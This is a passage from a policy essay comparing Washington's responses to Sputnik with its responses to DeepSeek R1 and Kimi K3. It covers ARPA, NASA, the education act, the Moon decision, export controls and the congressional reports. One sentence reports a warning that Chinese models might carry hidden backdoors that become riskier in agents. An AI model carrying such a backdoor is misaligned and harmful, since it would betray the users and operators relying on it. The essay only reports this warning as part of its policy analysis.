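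The eight-month estimate applies to V3, and R1 was closer to the frontier. OpenAI had released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and the full version in December. If R1 matched o1, as DeepSeek reported, it came between six weeks and four months later. Release dates can understate the gap, because the leading laboratories may already have something better. In December OpenAI had also announced o3, a much stronger successor to o1. Still, a politician who heard "eight months behind" in April 2025 heard the more reassuring of two reasonable estimates.

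### Did Americans panic in 1957?

Launius describes the American mood on the day after Sputnik as "hysteria". Another historian, Yanek Mieczkowski, argues that the great majority of Americans did not panic and that "elite voices", mostly politicians and journalists, created the crisis. Some of these people sincerely thought the country was in danger. Others saw that Eisenhower was vulnerable, and the defense industry and scientists saw a chance to get more government money.

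The polls mostly support Mieczkowski's view. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of outer space in American foreign policy, collects several of them. When interviewers asked people in Baltimore to name the most important event of the previous week, 59 percent chose the satellite. Others named the World Series, the fight over school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas, or their own affairs. Sputnik surprised more than half of Americans, but 44 percent said they were not surprised. In Washington and Chicago, Gallup found that 46 percent thought Sputnik had not seriously hurt American prestige and 43 percent thought it had. Donald Michael, a political scientist who studied the polls, concluded that they "did not indicate unanimous psychological shock".

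Another survey, apparently conducted in the spring of 1957, before Sputnik was launched, found that 54 percent of Americans had never heard of Earth satellites. Historians sometimes cite this as a sign of indifference to Sputnik, but it shows how little people knew before the launch. That may have made it easier for politicians and reporters to tell them what Sputnik meant.

Americans were worried, even if they did not panic. Forty-three percent thought their country had suffered a serious blow, and a politician can make good use of that much worry. The White House received hundreds of letters asking for more money for defense and science, and many of the writers begged Eisenhower to raise taxes to pay for it. Other writers were hopeful, and some wanted the first American satellite to be a symbol of peace and suggested calling it "Star of Hope". Eisenhower's approval rating fell from 79 percent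 in January 1957 to 57 percent in November, but Little Rock and a weak economy were also hurting him.

The timing also suggests that the alarm came from elites. According to NASA's history, the furor took several days to build while opinion-makers worked out what the launch meant for national security. If the public had panicked spontaneously, it would not have waited for them. Sputnik gave Congress an uneasy public that was willing to listen, which was apparently enough for it to act.

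### Johnson's hearings and the Gaither report

Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was entertaining guests at his Texas ranch when he heard about Sputnik. An aide recalled that Johnson began planning an investigation that night. Another Democrat, Stuart Symington, wanted the full Armed Services Committee to investigate and blamed Eisenhower's budget cuts. Johnson kept the hearings in the preparedness subcommittee, which he chaired. Both men hoped to run for president in 1960, and Johnson calculated that a bipartisan inquiry would make him look like a statesman and Symington like a partisan.

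The hearings opened on 25 November, seven weeks after the launch. They gave the alarm a public forum in Washington when it might otherwise have faded, and more bad news followed, including Vanguard's explosion in front of the press on 6 December. By 7 January Johnson was telling Democratic senators that whoever controlled outer space would have "total control over the earth". Most of the fear in October had been about missiles, but Johnson had turned it into a demand that the United States win in space. He blamed the administration for letting the annual budget set the limits.

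A secret report by the Gaither committee heightened the military alarm. Eisenhower had appointed the committee in April 1957, six months before Sputnik, to study a $40 billion proposal for shelters against nuclear attack. It went well beyond that question, warning that Soviet military spending would be double America's by the end of the 1960s and that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. Its main proposals were to raise the planned number of ICBMs from 80 to 600 and of medium-range missiles from 60 to 240. These and related measures would cost an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year for five years.

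The National Security Council discussed the report on 7 November. It leaked within a month, and in December the *Washington Post* wrote that the report showed the country "in the gravest danger in its history".

The committee had compared American missiles with what it assumed the Soviet Union had already built, and the U-2 photographs gave Eisenhower good reason to think the assumption was wrong. According to the historian David Snead, its members also never estimated how likely a Soviet attack was. Sputnik did not cause the study, which began in April, but it determined how people read the result. In a calmer autumn, an alarming report from a committee that had exceeded its instructions might have been ignored. Eisenhower could not rebut it in public without revealing the U-2, and he accepted an increase of about $2 billion in the defense budget that he considered unnecessary. The increase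 was well below what the committee had asked for, so his private knowledge limited the response, though it could not prevent one.

### The alarm of January 2025

The DeepSeek alarm began in the stock market. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on 27 January 2025, erasing a record $593 billion of its market value, and American technology companies together lost about $1 trillion. According to Roberts, shares fell because DeepSeek had shown that a competitive model needed less computing power than investors had thought, and because American AI companies faced stronger Chinese competition than their share prices had allowed for.

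Nvidia's $593 billion loss in market value mainly reflected a worry that customers would buy fewer chips, which would mean America had been planning to spend too much on AI infrastructure. The figure therefore doesn't measure American fear of China. Politicians took the same event as a sign that America had to try harder, and only their alarm resembles the fear of 1957.

The investors' alarm was also short. Nvidia's shares regained almost 9 percent the next day, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion. In *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Yasir Atalan argued that cheaper training would probably raise the demand for chips, because people often use more of a resource when they can use it more efficiently, an effect known as Jevons' paradox.

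The people who spoke loudest in that week wanted different things:

- **Marc Andreessen** had welcomed R1 as a gift even while calling it a "Sputnik moment". His firm invests in AI start-ups and had campaigned against regulating them, so he had good reason to want Washington to leave open models alone.
- **President Trump** called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", a remark that Brown, in *China’s DeepSeek illustrates how AI is shaping our political norms*, also recalls. Trump addressed it to American industry, which he wanted to compete harder, and he added that a cheaper way of building AI was a good thing.
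- **David Sacks**, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that R1 proved the president right to have revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which in Sacks' view had held American companies back. The next day he said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.
- **Chuck Schumer** called for a larger bipartisan effort. In May 2024 he and three other senators had already proposed spending $32 billion a year on AI research outside defense.

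Each of them used DeepSeek to support something he already wanted, as Kingdon's account of policy windows predicts. But none of the four asked the government to build AGI. Although the US-China Commission's proposal was already public, the most prominent people raising the alarm did not take it up.

There is no sign of a general panic among the American public either. Many people responded by downloading DeepSeek's free chatbot, which rose to the top of the app stores. People used it more than 800 million times in March, according to Fist, compared with 5 billion times for ChatGPT. Americans could try the rival's technology on their phones and judge it for themselves, whereas in 1957 they could only look for Sputnik in the night sky or listen to it on the radio.

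### How two countries talked about one model

Liu and Widder studied the alarm in more detail by comparing four sets of texts from the months after R1's release: US government documents, articles from the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, discussions on Reddit, and discussions on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They looked at three themes, each tied to something physical: sovereignty to chips, scale to data centers, and openness to the files that hold a model's weights.

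Their best example is the H800 chip, which meant something different in each set of texts. American officials treated it as a gap in export controls. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around them and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet presented the H800 as proof that the American blockade had failed and that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate. Reddit users talked mostly about Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu cheered for DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

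Liu and Widder found that neither government gave up its belief in scale after R1, even though the model had performed well with much less computing power than people thought necessary. American officials used the efficient Chinese models as another argument for energy dominance and for building data centers faster.

Liu and Widder describe a loop they call "discursive-material articulation". People justify spending, restrictions and new institutions by talking of a race. Once these exist, the same people cite them as proof of the race. For example, export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China. A Chinese company did well with it, and American officials took this as a reason for more controls.

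If Liu and Widder are right, a shock like DeepSeek mostly pushes a government further along the path it is already on. That would count against race scenarios in which one event leads a government that had left AI to private companies to start building it itself. The evidence is suggestive but limited. Comparing texts shows how officials justified their policies, but they may have adopted them for other reasons. The people who discuss DeepSeek on Reddit and Zhihu are technology enthusiasts, so their posts don't measure public opinion in 2025 as the Gallup polls do for 1957. Liu and Widder also conclude that "who is winning?" is the wrong question. Their study shows that people answer it to suit themselves, but one can still check Fist's answer of eight months.

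### Does the Sputnik comparison hold?

Fist, Roberts and Atalan all rejected the comparison. Fist called it "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading". He argued that Sputnik was a dramatic leap, while DeepSeek was still catching up. The Soviet Union kept its technology secret, while DeepSeek gave its models away. Soviet engineers had also used Soviet technology, while DeepSeek relied on American chips and on the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google researchers invented. Roberts pointed out that Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's methods and could combine them with far more computing power. Atalan added that, unlike the launch of the first satellite, AI advances through a series of small steps.

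The argument about a leap is the weakest of these. The US Army could have orbited a satellite in 1956, and the Soviet lead in missiles was a few months at most. The gap was exaggerated in Sputnik's case too, so an exaggerated gap cannot disqualify a later event from being a "Sputnik moment". The competition also continued after the first satellite, and the United States had launched 31 of its own by the end of 1960.

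The case for the comparison is political. In both years Washington was unprepared for something its rival had hardly hidden. Moscow had said it would launch a satellite, and DeepSeek had published its research and its choice of chips. Fist himself told Congress that DeepSeek had caught Washington off guard, much as Huawei had in 2023 with a phone containing an unexpectedly advanced Chinese chip. He wanted a government team, staffed by people who had worked on frontier models, to assess foreign AI before it made headlines. Without one, he said, officials had only DeepSeek's own account of R1 when they first reacted to it. Both rivals also boasted. Khrushchev did so in the *New York Times*, and Xinhua celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in front.

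But two of the differences bear directly on whether such an event leads to a state project. One is the threat to life. In 1957, Americans needed only one step of reasoning to see that a country that could put a satellite overhead could also land a warhead on an American city. R1 did roughly what an American product already did, and the danger was harder to picture. Fist warned that Chinese models might contain hidden backdoors, which would be a greater concern once companies let the models act on their own as agents, but he thought chatbots were probably not an acute threat.

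The other is DeepSeek's dependence on American hardware. In 2025 Washington could respond by restricting the supply of chips, which was cheaper than a national project. It had nothing to cut off in 1957, so it could respond only by building. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the embargo on high-end chips, not money, had always been his company's problem. Fist took this as proof that the controls gave Washington leverage and should stay. Roberts thought they had not yet taken full effect, because DeepSeek had bought its H800s before the United States banned their sale to China in October 2023.

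Atalan's verdict was "not a Sputnik moment, yet", but he warned that the next Chinese breakthrough might be one. Roberts described two possibilities. A Sputnik moment in the traditional sense could come from a different kind of AI, such as systems modeled on the brain, which Chinese scientists were exploring with government support while American companies invested in ever larger language models. Or China might put ordinary AI to better use in its factories, cities and offices, until American officials slowly realized that they had chosen the wrong path. In that case the gap could grow very large without any single event to open a policy window.

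## What Washington built after Sputnik

Sputnik opened a policy window, and the US government adopted four large measures between November 1957 and September 1958. The president got a science adviser, the Pentagon got ARPA, NASA replaced an older aeronautics agency, and the National Defense Education Act put federal money into student loans and science teaching. A level 5 response came only in May 1961, when President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to pay for landing a crew on the Moon.

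| Measure | What existed before the shock | Who decided, and when | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science adviser | A committee of scientists inside a planning agency | Eisenhower, November 1957 | 3 |
| ARPA | A 1954 proposal from a House subcommittee, and competing space projects in the armed services | Defense Secretary Neil McElroy, with Eisenhower's support, February 1958 | 3, with some 4 |
| NASA | NACA, an aeronautics agency with about 8,000 staff | Eisenhower and Congress, March to July 1958 | 3, then 4 |
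| National Defense Education Act | Plans for student aid that had never become law | Congress and Eisenhower, September 1958 | 4 |
| Moon landing | By April 1961, NASA itself, a feasibility study and large rockets in development | Kennedy, then Congress, May 1961 | 5 |

### A science adviser in the White House

Eisenhower already had a Science Advisory Committee in the Office of Defense Mobilization. He met with it on 15 October 1957, in a meeting his staff had arranged before Sputnik, and asked whether the Soviets were outdistancing American science. Isidor Rabi, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, suggested that he appoint a science adviser, and Eisenhower said he had often felt the need for such help. On 7 November he announced on television that he had chosen James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The committee moved to the White House later that month,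 and Killian became its chairman.

Killian was not a scientist, but he was good at speaking for scientists, and Eisenhower had trusted him since 1954, when he asked Killian to lead a panel on military technology. In June 1956 Killian told a Senate subcommittee that the Soviet Union was training more scientists and engineers than the United States and turning ideas into weapons faster. He wanted more basic research, and he thought modern weapons had made the division of work between the Army, Navy and Air Force obsolete. According to a history that ARPA commissioned in 1975, he and his colleagues had "a rather complete agenda" ready when Sputnik went up.

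So the advice was mostly old, but the shock changed who listened to it. Killian now attended cabinet and National Security Council meetings and had a large part in designing NASA. His appointment is about the smallest kind of level 3 response, since it moved a committee and created a post but gave neither a program to run.

In the same speech Eisenhower gave more authority to the Pentagon's director of guided missiles, who was supposed to stop the armed services from blocking one another. The ARPA history calls this a cosmetic move with no lasting effect.

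### ARPA and the quarrel between the services

Neil McElroy, who came from the soap company Procter & Gamble, took office as secretary of defense five days after the launch. He soon found that each of the three services wanted space for itself. Navy officers regarded space above the oceans as a natural extension of the sea. Army officers called the Moon "the high ground" and thought the Army should take it. The services competed because nobody had decided which of them would operate future weapons, and each hoped to keep what it developed first. The Army and the Air Force were already building nearly identical missiles, which infuriated Eisenhower.

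Charles Thomas, the president of the chemical company Monsanto, and the nuclear physicist Ernest Lawrence were among the people who brought ideas to McElroy. They discussed a new Manhattan Project for space. McElroy, the official best placed to start one, rejected it as infeasible in peacetime. A level 5 response was therefore among the options after Sputnik.

Thomas and Lawrence also urged McElroy to create a strong research agency that would report directly to him. He liked the idea, perhaps because he had set up a small group for "blue-sky research" at Procter & Gamble. A House subcommittee had made a similar proposal in 1954, recommending that the defense secretary's office fund basic research itself, outside the military services. The ARPA history describes this as inventing an ARPA on paper, but the subcommittee wanted basic research, while McElroy mainly wanted somebody to take charge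 of satellites and missile defense.

On 6 November McElroy asked his lawyer whether he could set up the agency that became ARPA without a new law, and two weeks later he announced it to Congress. The military services fought the plan hard. They tried to delete the words "manage" and "operate" from the draft charter, because operations were supposed to be their role alone. In December, while McElroy was in Europe, the Air Force set up its own space directorate, which he forced it to withdraw. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile program, told senators that ARPA would be "a very great mistake".

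Eisenhower settled the matter in his State of the Union message of 9 January 1958. He said that America wanted harmful rivalries between the services stopped, and he endorsed McElroy's plan to put satellites and missile defense under one organization. The ARPA history calls it "exceedingly doubtful" that any secretary could have succeeded without his support.

The one-page directive that founded ARPA on 7 February 1958 made the agency responsible for whatever advanced research projects the secretary of defense assigned to it, one at a time or by category. The director reported to the secretary and could sign contracts with companies and universities, but had to use existing military facilities as far as practicable. The directive did not mention a satellite, a weapon or a deadline. McElroy told his staff that he wanted to stop the services from duplicating one another's space projects, and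 to have a way of doing research that none of them wanted to do. Congress authorized the Defense Department to run space projects for only one year, which left open who would run them after that.

For the fiscal year that began in July 1958, ARPA received $520 million:

- $157.4 million for defense against missiles;
- $152.0 million for reconnaissance satellites;
- $138.2 million for other military space technology, including work on crewed flight;
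- $72.0 million for scientific satellites;
- $0.4 million to run the agency.

About 70 percent of the total was for space. ARPA's leaders had been in their jobs for barely a month when they had to present this budget, and according to the history, they pulled the $500 million figure "out of the air". Some of the money was not new, because the services would have spent it on the same projects.

The staff then planned for a budget of about $2 billion. Their first estimate was $2.5 billion, but each project officer had included a full set of backup rockets, and removing the excess saved most of a billion dollars. A July 1959 projection put annual spending at $1.86 billion by 1966. ARPA never came close to these figures because it was already losing the programs they were meant to fund.

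Eisenhower had approved ARPA's first space projects in March 1958 on the condition that a civilian space agency, if Congress created one, might take some of them. Within a year NASA was getting many of the important ones. The military services took back most of the rest, and by 1960 ARPA had little space work left. Its budget fell to a low of $186 million, 64 percent below its starting level. ARPA's first director, Roy Johnson, had left a $158,000 job at General Electric for one that paid $18,000. He campaigned for a large military space program, which annoyed Eisenhower and Killian, and he left disillusioned in late 1959.

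ARPA was a stopgap against rivalry among the military services. For about two years it kept them from running three separate space programs, but they never accepted it. In 1958 Congress created a more senior official, the director of defense research and engineering, to supervise all of the Pentagon's research, including ARPA's. Admiral John Clark, ARPA's first deputy director, came to see it as only "a finger in the dike" until the government worked out what to do in space. The agency survived by working on missile defense, nuclear test detection, rocket fuels and new materials. It was a level 3 response with some level 4 money, and it lacked the single goal that could have made it level 5.

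### How NACA became NASA

The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) had studied flight since 1915. By 1958 it had about 8,000 employees and a research budget of more than $100 million. A committee of scientists and engineers ran it cautiously and with little interest in politics. Its engineers had begun to work on space in the 1950s, and after Sputnik 2 its leaders started telling Congress and the White House that NACA should lead the civilian space program. They argued that because spacecraft also fly, the law of 1915 already gave NACA the authority to do so.

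Washington rejected three other plans. The Defense Department already had most of the rockets and rocket engineers, and it argued that dividing the work would waste time the country did not have. But White House officials wanted to show the world that American aims in space were peaceful, and to keep military needs from limiting what scientists could study. Some members of Congress preferred the Atomic Energy Commission, but it specialized in one form of energy, and rockets burned chemical fuel. Senators Hubert Humphrey and John McClellan proposed a Department of Science and Technology, which would have taken too long to organize.

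These objections came from the Budget Bureau, which advised the president on spending and on how to organize the government. *The Budget Bureau's Administrative Doctrine and the Creation of an Independent NASA* (Finan, 2023) gives the most detailed account of its role.

Accounts differ on when Eisenhower decided on a civilian space agency. Finan writes that Killian recommended one by mid-December 1957 and that Eisenhower privately agreed. But according to NASA's history, Killian was still offering him options on 30 December, including a central space laboratory under the Defense Department. Launius writes that Eisenhower gave in only on 4 February 1958, when he asked Killian's committee for a plan. Eisenhower probably favored civilian control early and left the form open. On 5 March, Killian, Budget Director Percival Brundage and Nelson Rockefeller, who chaired a committee on government organization,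 recommended a strengthened NACA. Eisenhower approved it the same day and wanted a bill by early April.

The drafters argued mainly over who would be in charge. NACA's leaders wanted a board of experts to keep real power, as theirs had. William Finan Jr., the Budget Bureau official who coordinated the work, insisted on a single head appointed by the president, so that one person would be accountable for failures. Eisenhower agreed because he thought research committees had "failed badly" to control money. The Defense Department had no seat in the drafting group. Killian expected its objections to cause delay.

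The bill's authorship is still disputed. Paul Dembling, NACA's lawyer, later said that the Budget Bureau had made only a few changes to his draft. Finan, the son of the Budget Bureau official and so an interested party, says this is wrong. The drafts support Finan on the main point. Dembling's first version amended the 1915 law and created no new agency, while the administration's bill abolished NACA and transferred its staff and property to a new one.

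Eisenhower sent the bill to Congress on 2 April, and hearings began within two weeks. On 15 May the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 3, which weighed almost 3,000 pounds, and the editor of *Aviation Week* hoped that it would prod the "Congressional nitpickers" into action. The House passed its bill on 2 June, and the Senate followed two weeks later. The hearings were well under way before the satellite flew, which is a reason not to credit it for the bill's passage. The last obstacle was a policy board that the Senate wanted and Eisenhower considered a threat to his authority. Lyndon Johnson resolved the dispute by suggesting that the president chair the board.

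NASA opened on 1 October 1958 with a budget of about $340 million and 8,240 employees, 8,000 of whom (97 percent) came from NACA. Unlike NACA, it would build and fly spacecraft as well as do research, and its head answered to the president. But its founding law set broad objectives, from new knowledge of space to cooperation with other countries, and gave no destination or date. NASA was a level 3 response in 1958 and became a level 4 response as its budget grew.

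### The National Defense Education Act

Federal aid for schools and students had failed in Congress for years before Sputnik. Southern members feared the government would use it against segregation, Protestants and Catholics disagreed about church schools, and many conservatives thought the federal government should stay out of education. The Senate passed general aid bills in 1948 and 1949, but the House did not pass them. In 1956 the House voted down a bill to build schools, and in July 1957, ten weeks before Sputnik, it defeated another by 208 votes to 203.

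Two Alabama Democrats, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, had long wanted federal help for college students. Elliott had introduced scholarship bills since his first years in Congress, and his subcommittee held hearings on student aid in the summer of 1957. Officials at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare were also studying the subject. So the core of the later act, money for students who could not otherwise afford college, already had experienced sponsors before October 1957. There was no complete bill until Hill, Elliott and the administration put together their packages during the winter of 1957–58, adding or enlarging the parts on science, mathematics and foreign languages.

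The other new element was the word "defense". Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of Hill's committee, suggested after Sputnik that an education bill might get through the House if its sponsors called it a defense bill. He later called the title horrible but said it had worked. This closely matches Kingdon's description of advocates attaching an old solution to a new problem. Killian and the other scientists helped by insisting that the Soviet Union was training more engineers, and Eisenhower told the country in November that it had not given scientific education a high enough priority.

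Eisenhower wanted a much smaller program than Hill and Elliott did. His administration asked for 10,000 scholarships a year, while they asked for 40,000. Congress removed the general scholarships and offered loans instead. The act that Eisenhower signed on 2 September 1958 provided about $1 billion over four years. Besides the loans, it paid for graduate fellowships, equipment for teaching science and languages, and testing to find able pupils. *Eisenhower for Our Time* describes him as uncomfortable with a larger federal role in education, but successful in scaling back what others wanted.

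Sputnik changed the result in the House, where a less ambitious school bill had failed the year before. But the reformers already had their ideas before the launch, and they did not get everything they asked for. The act is a clear case of level 4, since it put more public money into science and education without directing anyone to build anything.

### Eisenhower's refusal to race

Eisenhower did not want a crash effort in space, which would have needed his support. On 4 February 1958, four days after Explorer 1 reached orbit, he and Republican congressional leaders discussed a proposal to send a probe to the Moon. He said he would rather have a good Redstone, the Army's short-range missile, because "we didn't have any enemies on the moon". When Senator William Knowland brought up the prestige of getting there first, Eisenhower conceded that work could go ahead if an existing rocket would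 do. ARPA made the attempt in August with an Air Force Thor missile, which exploded after 77 seconds.

The administration applied the same caution to the budget. In 1958 Killian and the Budget Bureau tried to limit ARPA and NASA's combined space funding to $300 million, excluding reconnaissance satellites. Herbert York, ARPA's chief scientist, and Hugh Dryden, who had led NACA's staff and became NASA's deputy head, replied that they could recommend no less than $400 million.

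Eisenhower had heard the argument about prestige before Sputnik, but he gave it less weight than missiles and a balanced budget. In 1955 Rockefeller warned the National Security Council that the contest to launch a satellite was "a race that we cannot afford to lose". A year later, intelligence officers told Eisenhower that the Soviet Union would be able to launch one after November 1957. He therefore learned less from Sputnik than the public did, which may partly explain why it moved him less.

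Eisenhower did accept a modest program of crewed flight. In October 1958 NASA began Project Mercury to put one astronaut in orbit. By the end of 1960 NASA's engineers were planning Apollo, a spacecraft that would carry three people around the Moon. That December a panel of Eisenhower's science advisers estimated that a Moon landing would cost between $26 billion and $38 billion and might be possible around 1975. When somebody compared the venture to Columbus's voyage, Eisenhower said he was not about to hock his jewels, as Queen Isabella was supposed to have done. In his last budget message, in January 1961, he questioned whether there was any good scientific reason to send people into space after Mercury.

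The American government thus did not commit to landing people on the Moon, the project people now remember the space race for, until more than three years after Sputnik. During that time the Soviet Union kept shocking the public with new firsts, including the first probe to hit the Moon, in September 1959. President Eisenhower did not think a Moon landing program was the right response.

### How Kennedy chose the Moon

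Kennedy had criticized Eisenhower for falling behind, but he took office without a plan to land on the Moon. Before his inauguration, a panel of his advisers sharply criticized NASA in a report. James Webb, whom he appointed to run the agency in February 1961, recalled in his foreword to Rosholt's *An Administrative History of NASA, 1958-1963* (1966) that groups of scientists were questioning the merit of crewed flight and whether Mercury should continue. Webb and his deputies immediately set out to defend it and ask for more money. In March Kennedy agreed to spend more on large rockets but put off a decision about Apollo.

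On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Two days later Kennedy met his advisers at the White House and asked how the United States could catch up. On 17 April Cuban exiles trained by the Central Intelligence Agency landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. The invasion collapsed within three days and humiliated Kennedy.

On 20 April Kennedy sent a one-page memorandum to Johnson, now his vice president. He asked whether the country had a chance of beating the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon, a rocket landing on the Moon, or a rocket that would take a man there and back. He also asked whether there was any other space program that promised dramatic results and in which the United States could win. He was looking for a program that could beat the Soviets, and he did not ask which would be most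 useful to science or defense.

Von Braun gave the clearest answer in a letter to Johnson on 29 April. The rocket that had launched Gagarin was powerful enough that the Soviet Union could probably put up a small laboratory at any time, so the United States had little chance of doing that first. It had a "sporting chance" of being first to send a crew around the Moon, and an excellent chance of being first to land one. A landing would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as anything the Soviets had, and both countries would have to build it from scratch. The harder goal was therefore the better choice, because it removed the Soviet lead.

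The answer came so quickly because people at NASA had already been working on it. ARPA had started the large Saturn rocket in 1958 and later transferred it to NASA, which was also developing a much bigger engine. In February 1961 an internal committee led by the engineer George Low had concluded that a Moon landing was feasible within the decade for about $7 billion. On 5 May Alan Shepard's 15-minute flight into space showed that Mercury worked. Over the following weekend Webb, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and their staffs wrote a recommendation for a landing, justified mainly by national prestige. Kennedy announced the goal to Congress on 25 May, 43 days after Gagarin's flight. He said it should happen before the decade was out and would cost an additional $7 billion to $9 billion over five years. Congress approved the first money that summer with little opposition.

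It is impossible to cleanly separate Gagarin's influence on this from that of the Bay of Pigs, because the two events came five days apart. Kennedy was already asking how to catch up before the invasion began, so the flight prompted that question. The defeat in Cuba probably made him more willing to pay for a large program. In a November 1962 meeting with Webb, which he secretly recorded, Kennedy said that he was "not that interested in space" and that the spending made sense because of the race with the Soviets.

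This is the strongest case in the story for a shock that led to a level 5 response, and the response took only six weeks. But by 1961 the president wanted to compete, an agency existed to do the work, and its engineers had studied the goal and started work on the rockets. All three conditions were missing in October 1957, and Sputnik helped bring about the agency and the engineering work.

### Did Sputnik cause these measures or hasten them?

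Shanahan (2014), in *Eisenhower's Parallel Track*, argues that Sputnik "had no impact on the policies already in place". In his view, Eisenhower had been following a strategy since the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954 that combined long-range missiles, secret reconnaissance and a separate scientific program, and the Space Act was its logical next step. Launius, by contrast, calls NASA a "direct outgrowth" of the Sputnik crisis. The historian Robert Divine also treats Eisenhower's measures as a response to Sputnik, but he thinks events justified the president's refusal to do anything hasty or extreme. Divine faults Eisenhower, as quoted in *Eisenhower for Our Time*, for failing to convince Americans that "all was well in the world".

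Shanahan is persuasive about Eisenhower's aims. The reconnaissance satellite, missile and scientific satellite programs all began before October 1957, and Eisenhower kept science and the military apart both before and after Sputnik. But the claim that Sputnik had no impact goes too far. Eisenhower accepted a defense increase he considered unnecessary and an education program that made him uneasy, which he probably would not have done without Sputnik. Space policy changed too. The existing plan to launch scientific satellites for the International Geophysical Year did not call for a permanent agency. Killian and the Budget Bureau began to design one in December 1957, under pressure from Congress to act.

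Shanahan could fairly answer that somebody would have had to run civilian satellites after the Geophysical Year ended, and that NACA was an obvious candidate. Without Sputnik, it is easy to imagine a smaller NASA a few years later, and a science adviser too, since Eisenhower says he had wanted one anyway. It is harder to imagine ARPA, because the services hated it and McElroy needed an emergency to overrule them, or the education act, given the vote in the House. Sputnik therefore seems to have hastened NASA and the adviser, and to have caused the decisions to create ARPA and pass the education act, though not the ideas behind them.

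Sputnik also sped up missile programs. The administration spent faster on the Atlas, Titan and Polaris missiles, and it ordered both the Army's and the Air Force's rival intermediate-range missiles instead of choosing between them. But the government had decided to build an intercontinental missile before Sputnik, and that program had the marks of a level 5 project. Eisenhower had sped it up after 1954, when a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann reported that lighter nuclear warheads had made such a missile practical. The public knew little about the program, which had begun much as the atomic bomb had, with secret advice from scientists. Of the three great American projects, only the Moon landing followed a public shock, and it had the least military use.

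## What Washington did after DeepSeek and Kimi K3

In the two years after DeepSeek released R1, the US government kept the company's app off many government devices, tightened and then loosened controls on chip exports to China, published an AI Action Plan, and started the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in science. None of these is a national AGI project. The Genesis Mission only weakly qualifies as level 4, because most of its money came from existing research budgets. The measures that name DeepSeek reach only level 2.

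Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a second test. It did better against American models than R1 had, but the responses up to December 2026 stayed at levels 1 and 2.

| Measure | Date | Names DeepSeek or Kimi K3? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's chip export rule | 13 January 2025 | No | 2 |
| Biden's order on data centers | 14 January 2025 | No | 4, in land instead of money |
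| Stargate | 21 January 2025 | No | 1, since the money was private |
| Trump's first AI order | 23 January 2025 | No | 1 |
| Bans on government devices | From January 2025 | DeepSeek | 2 |
| House hearing and Select Committee report | April 2025 | DeepSeek | 1 |
| License requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | April 2025, reversed in July | No | 2, then undone |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | No | 1, with small steps at 3 and 4 |
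| Genesis Mission | From November 2025 | No | 3, with some 4 |
| Permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China | December 2025 | No | Loosening of level 2 |
| Rule on remote access to chips | November 2026 | No | 2 |
| House chairmen's report on open-weight models | November 2026 | DeepSeek | 1 |
| US–China talks on AI | May to November 2026 | No | 1 |

### What Washington had already decided

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups for chip exports. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China remained barred. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but did not cover open-weight models. That same week, the Commerce Department put Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer now known as Z.ai, on the same restricted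 list as Huawei.

On 14 January Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to offer federal land for very large AI data centers. Each department had to find at least three sites, and companies that built there would pay for the construction. DeepSeek's V3 had been out for less than three weeks, which was far too short to draft the order.

Stargate also began before it was announced. Reporters had written about an OpenAI supercomputer project of that name in 2024, and construction in Abilene, Texas, was under way before Trump presented the venture at the White House on 21 January. The partners promised to invest $100 billion of the $500 billion immediately. Trump offered to use emergency powers to help them get electricity, but offered no public money.

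Two days later he signed his first AI order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It required officials to review Biden's AI policies and write an action plan within 180 days. R1 had been released three days earlier, but the order does not mention it. Crossan and Franco (2025), in *Genesis Mission Seeks to Bolster Scientific Discovery, National Security, Energy Dominance*, trace the later Genesis Mission to this order and the resulting plan. Trump therefore ordered a national AI plan four days before the market fell, although DeepSeek could still have influenced its contents.

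### Device bans and the House report on DeepSeek

Officials responded first by blocking the DeepSeek app. The Navy told its personnel not to use it in late January, NASA did the same within days, and on 31 January Texas became the first state to ban it from government devices. New York and Virginia followed in February. Officials worried mainly that the app sent users' data to servers in China, an objection they had already raised against TikTok.

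Congress took longer to act. In early February, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from all federal devices. It had not become law by the end of 2025, but the annual defense authorization act, which Trump signed that December, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. Senator Josh Hawley's much broader bill, introduced on 29 January, would have banned the import of Chinese AI and the export of American AI to China, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. It did not get a vote in 2025.

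The House Science Committee held its DeepSeek hearing, where Fist testified, on 8 April. Eight days later the House Select Committee on China released a report, "DeepSeek Unmasked", signed by the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi. They accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party, altering answers to suit party propaganda, and training on unlawfully obtained material (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). They also demanded that Nvidia explain how DeepSeek got its chips.

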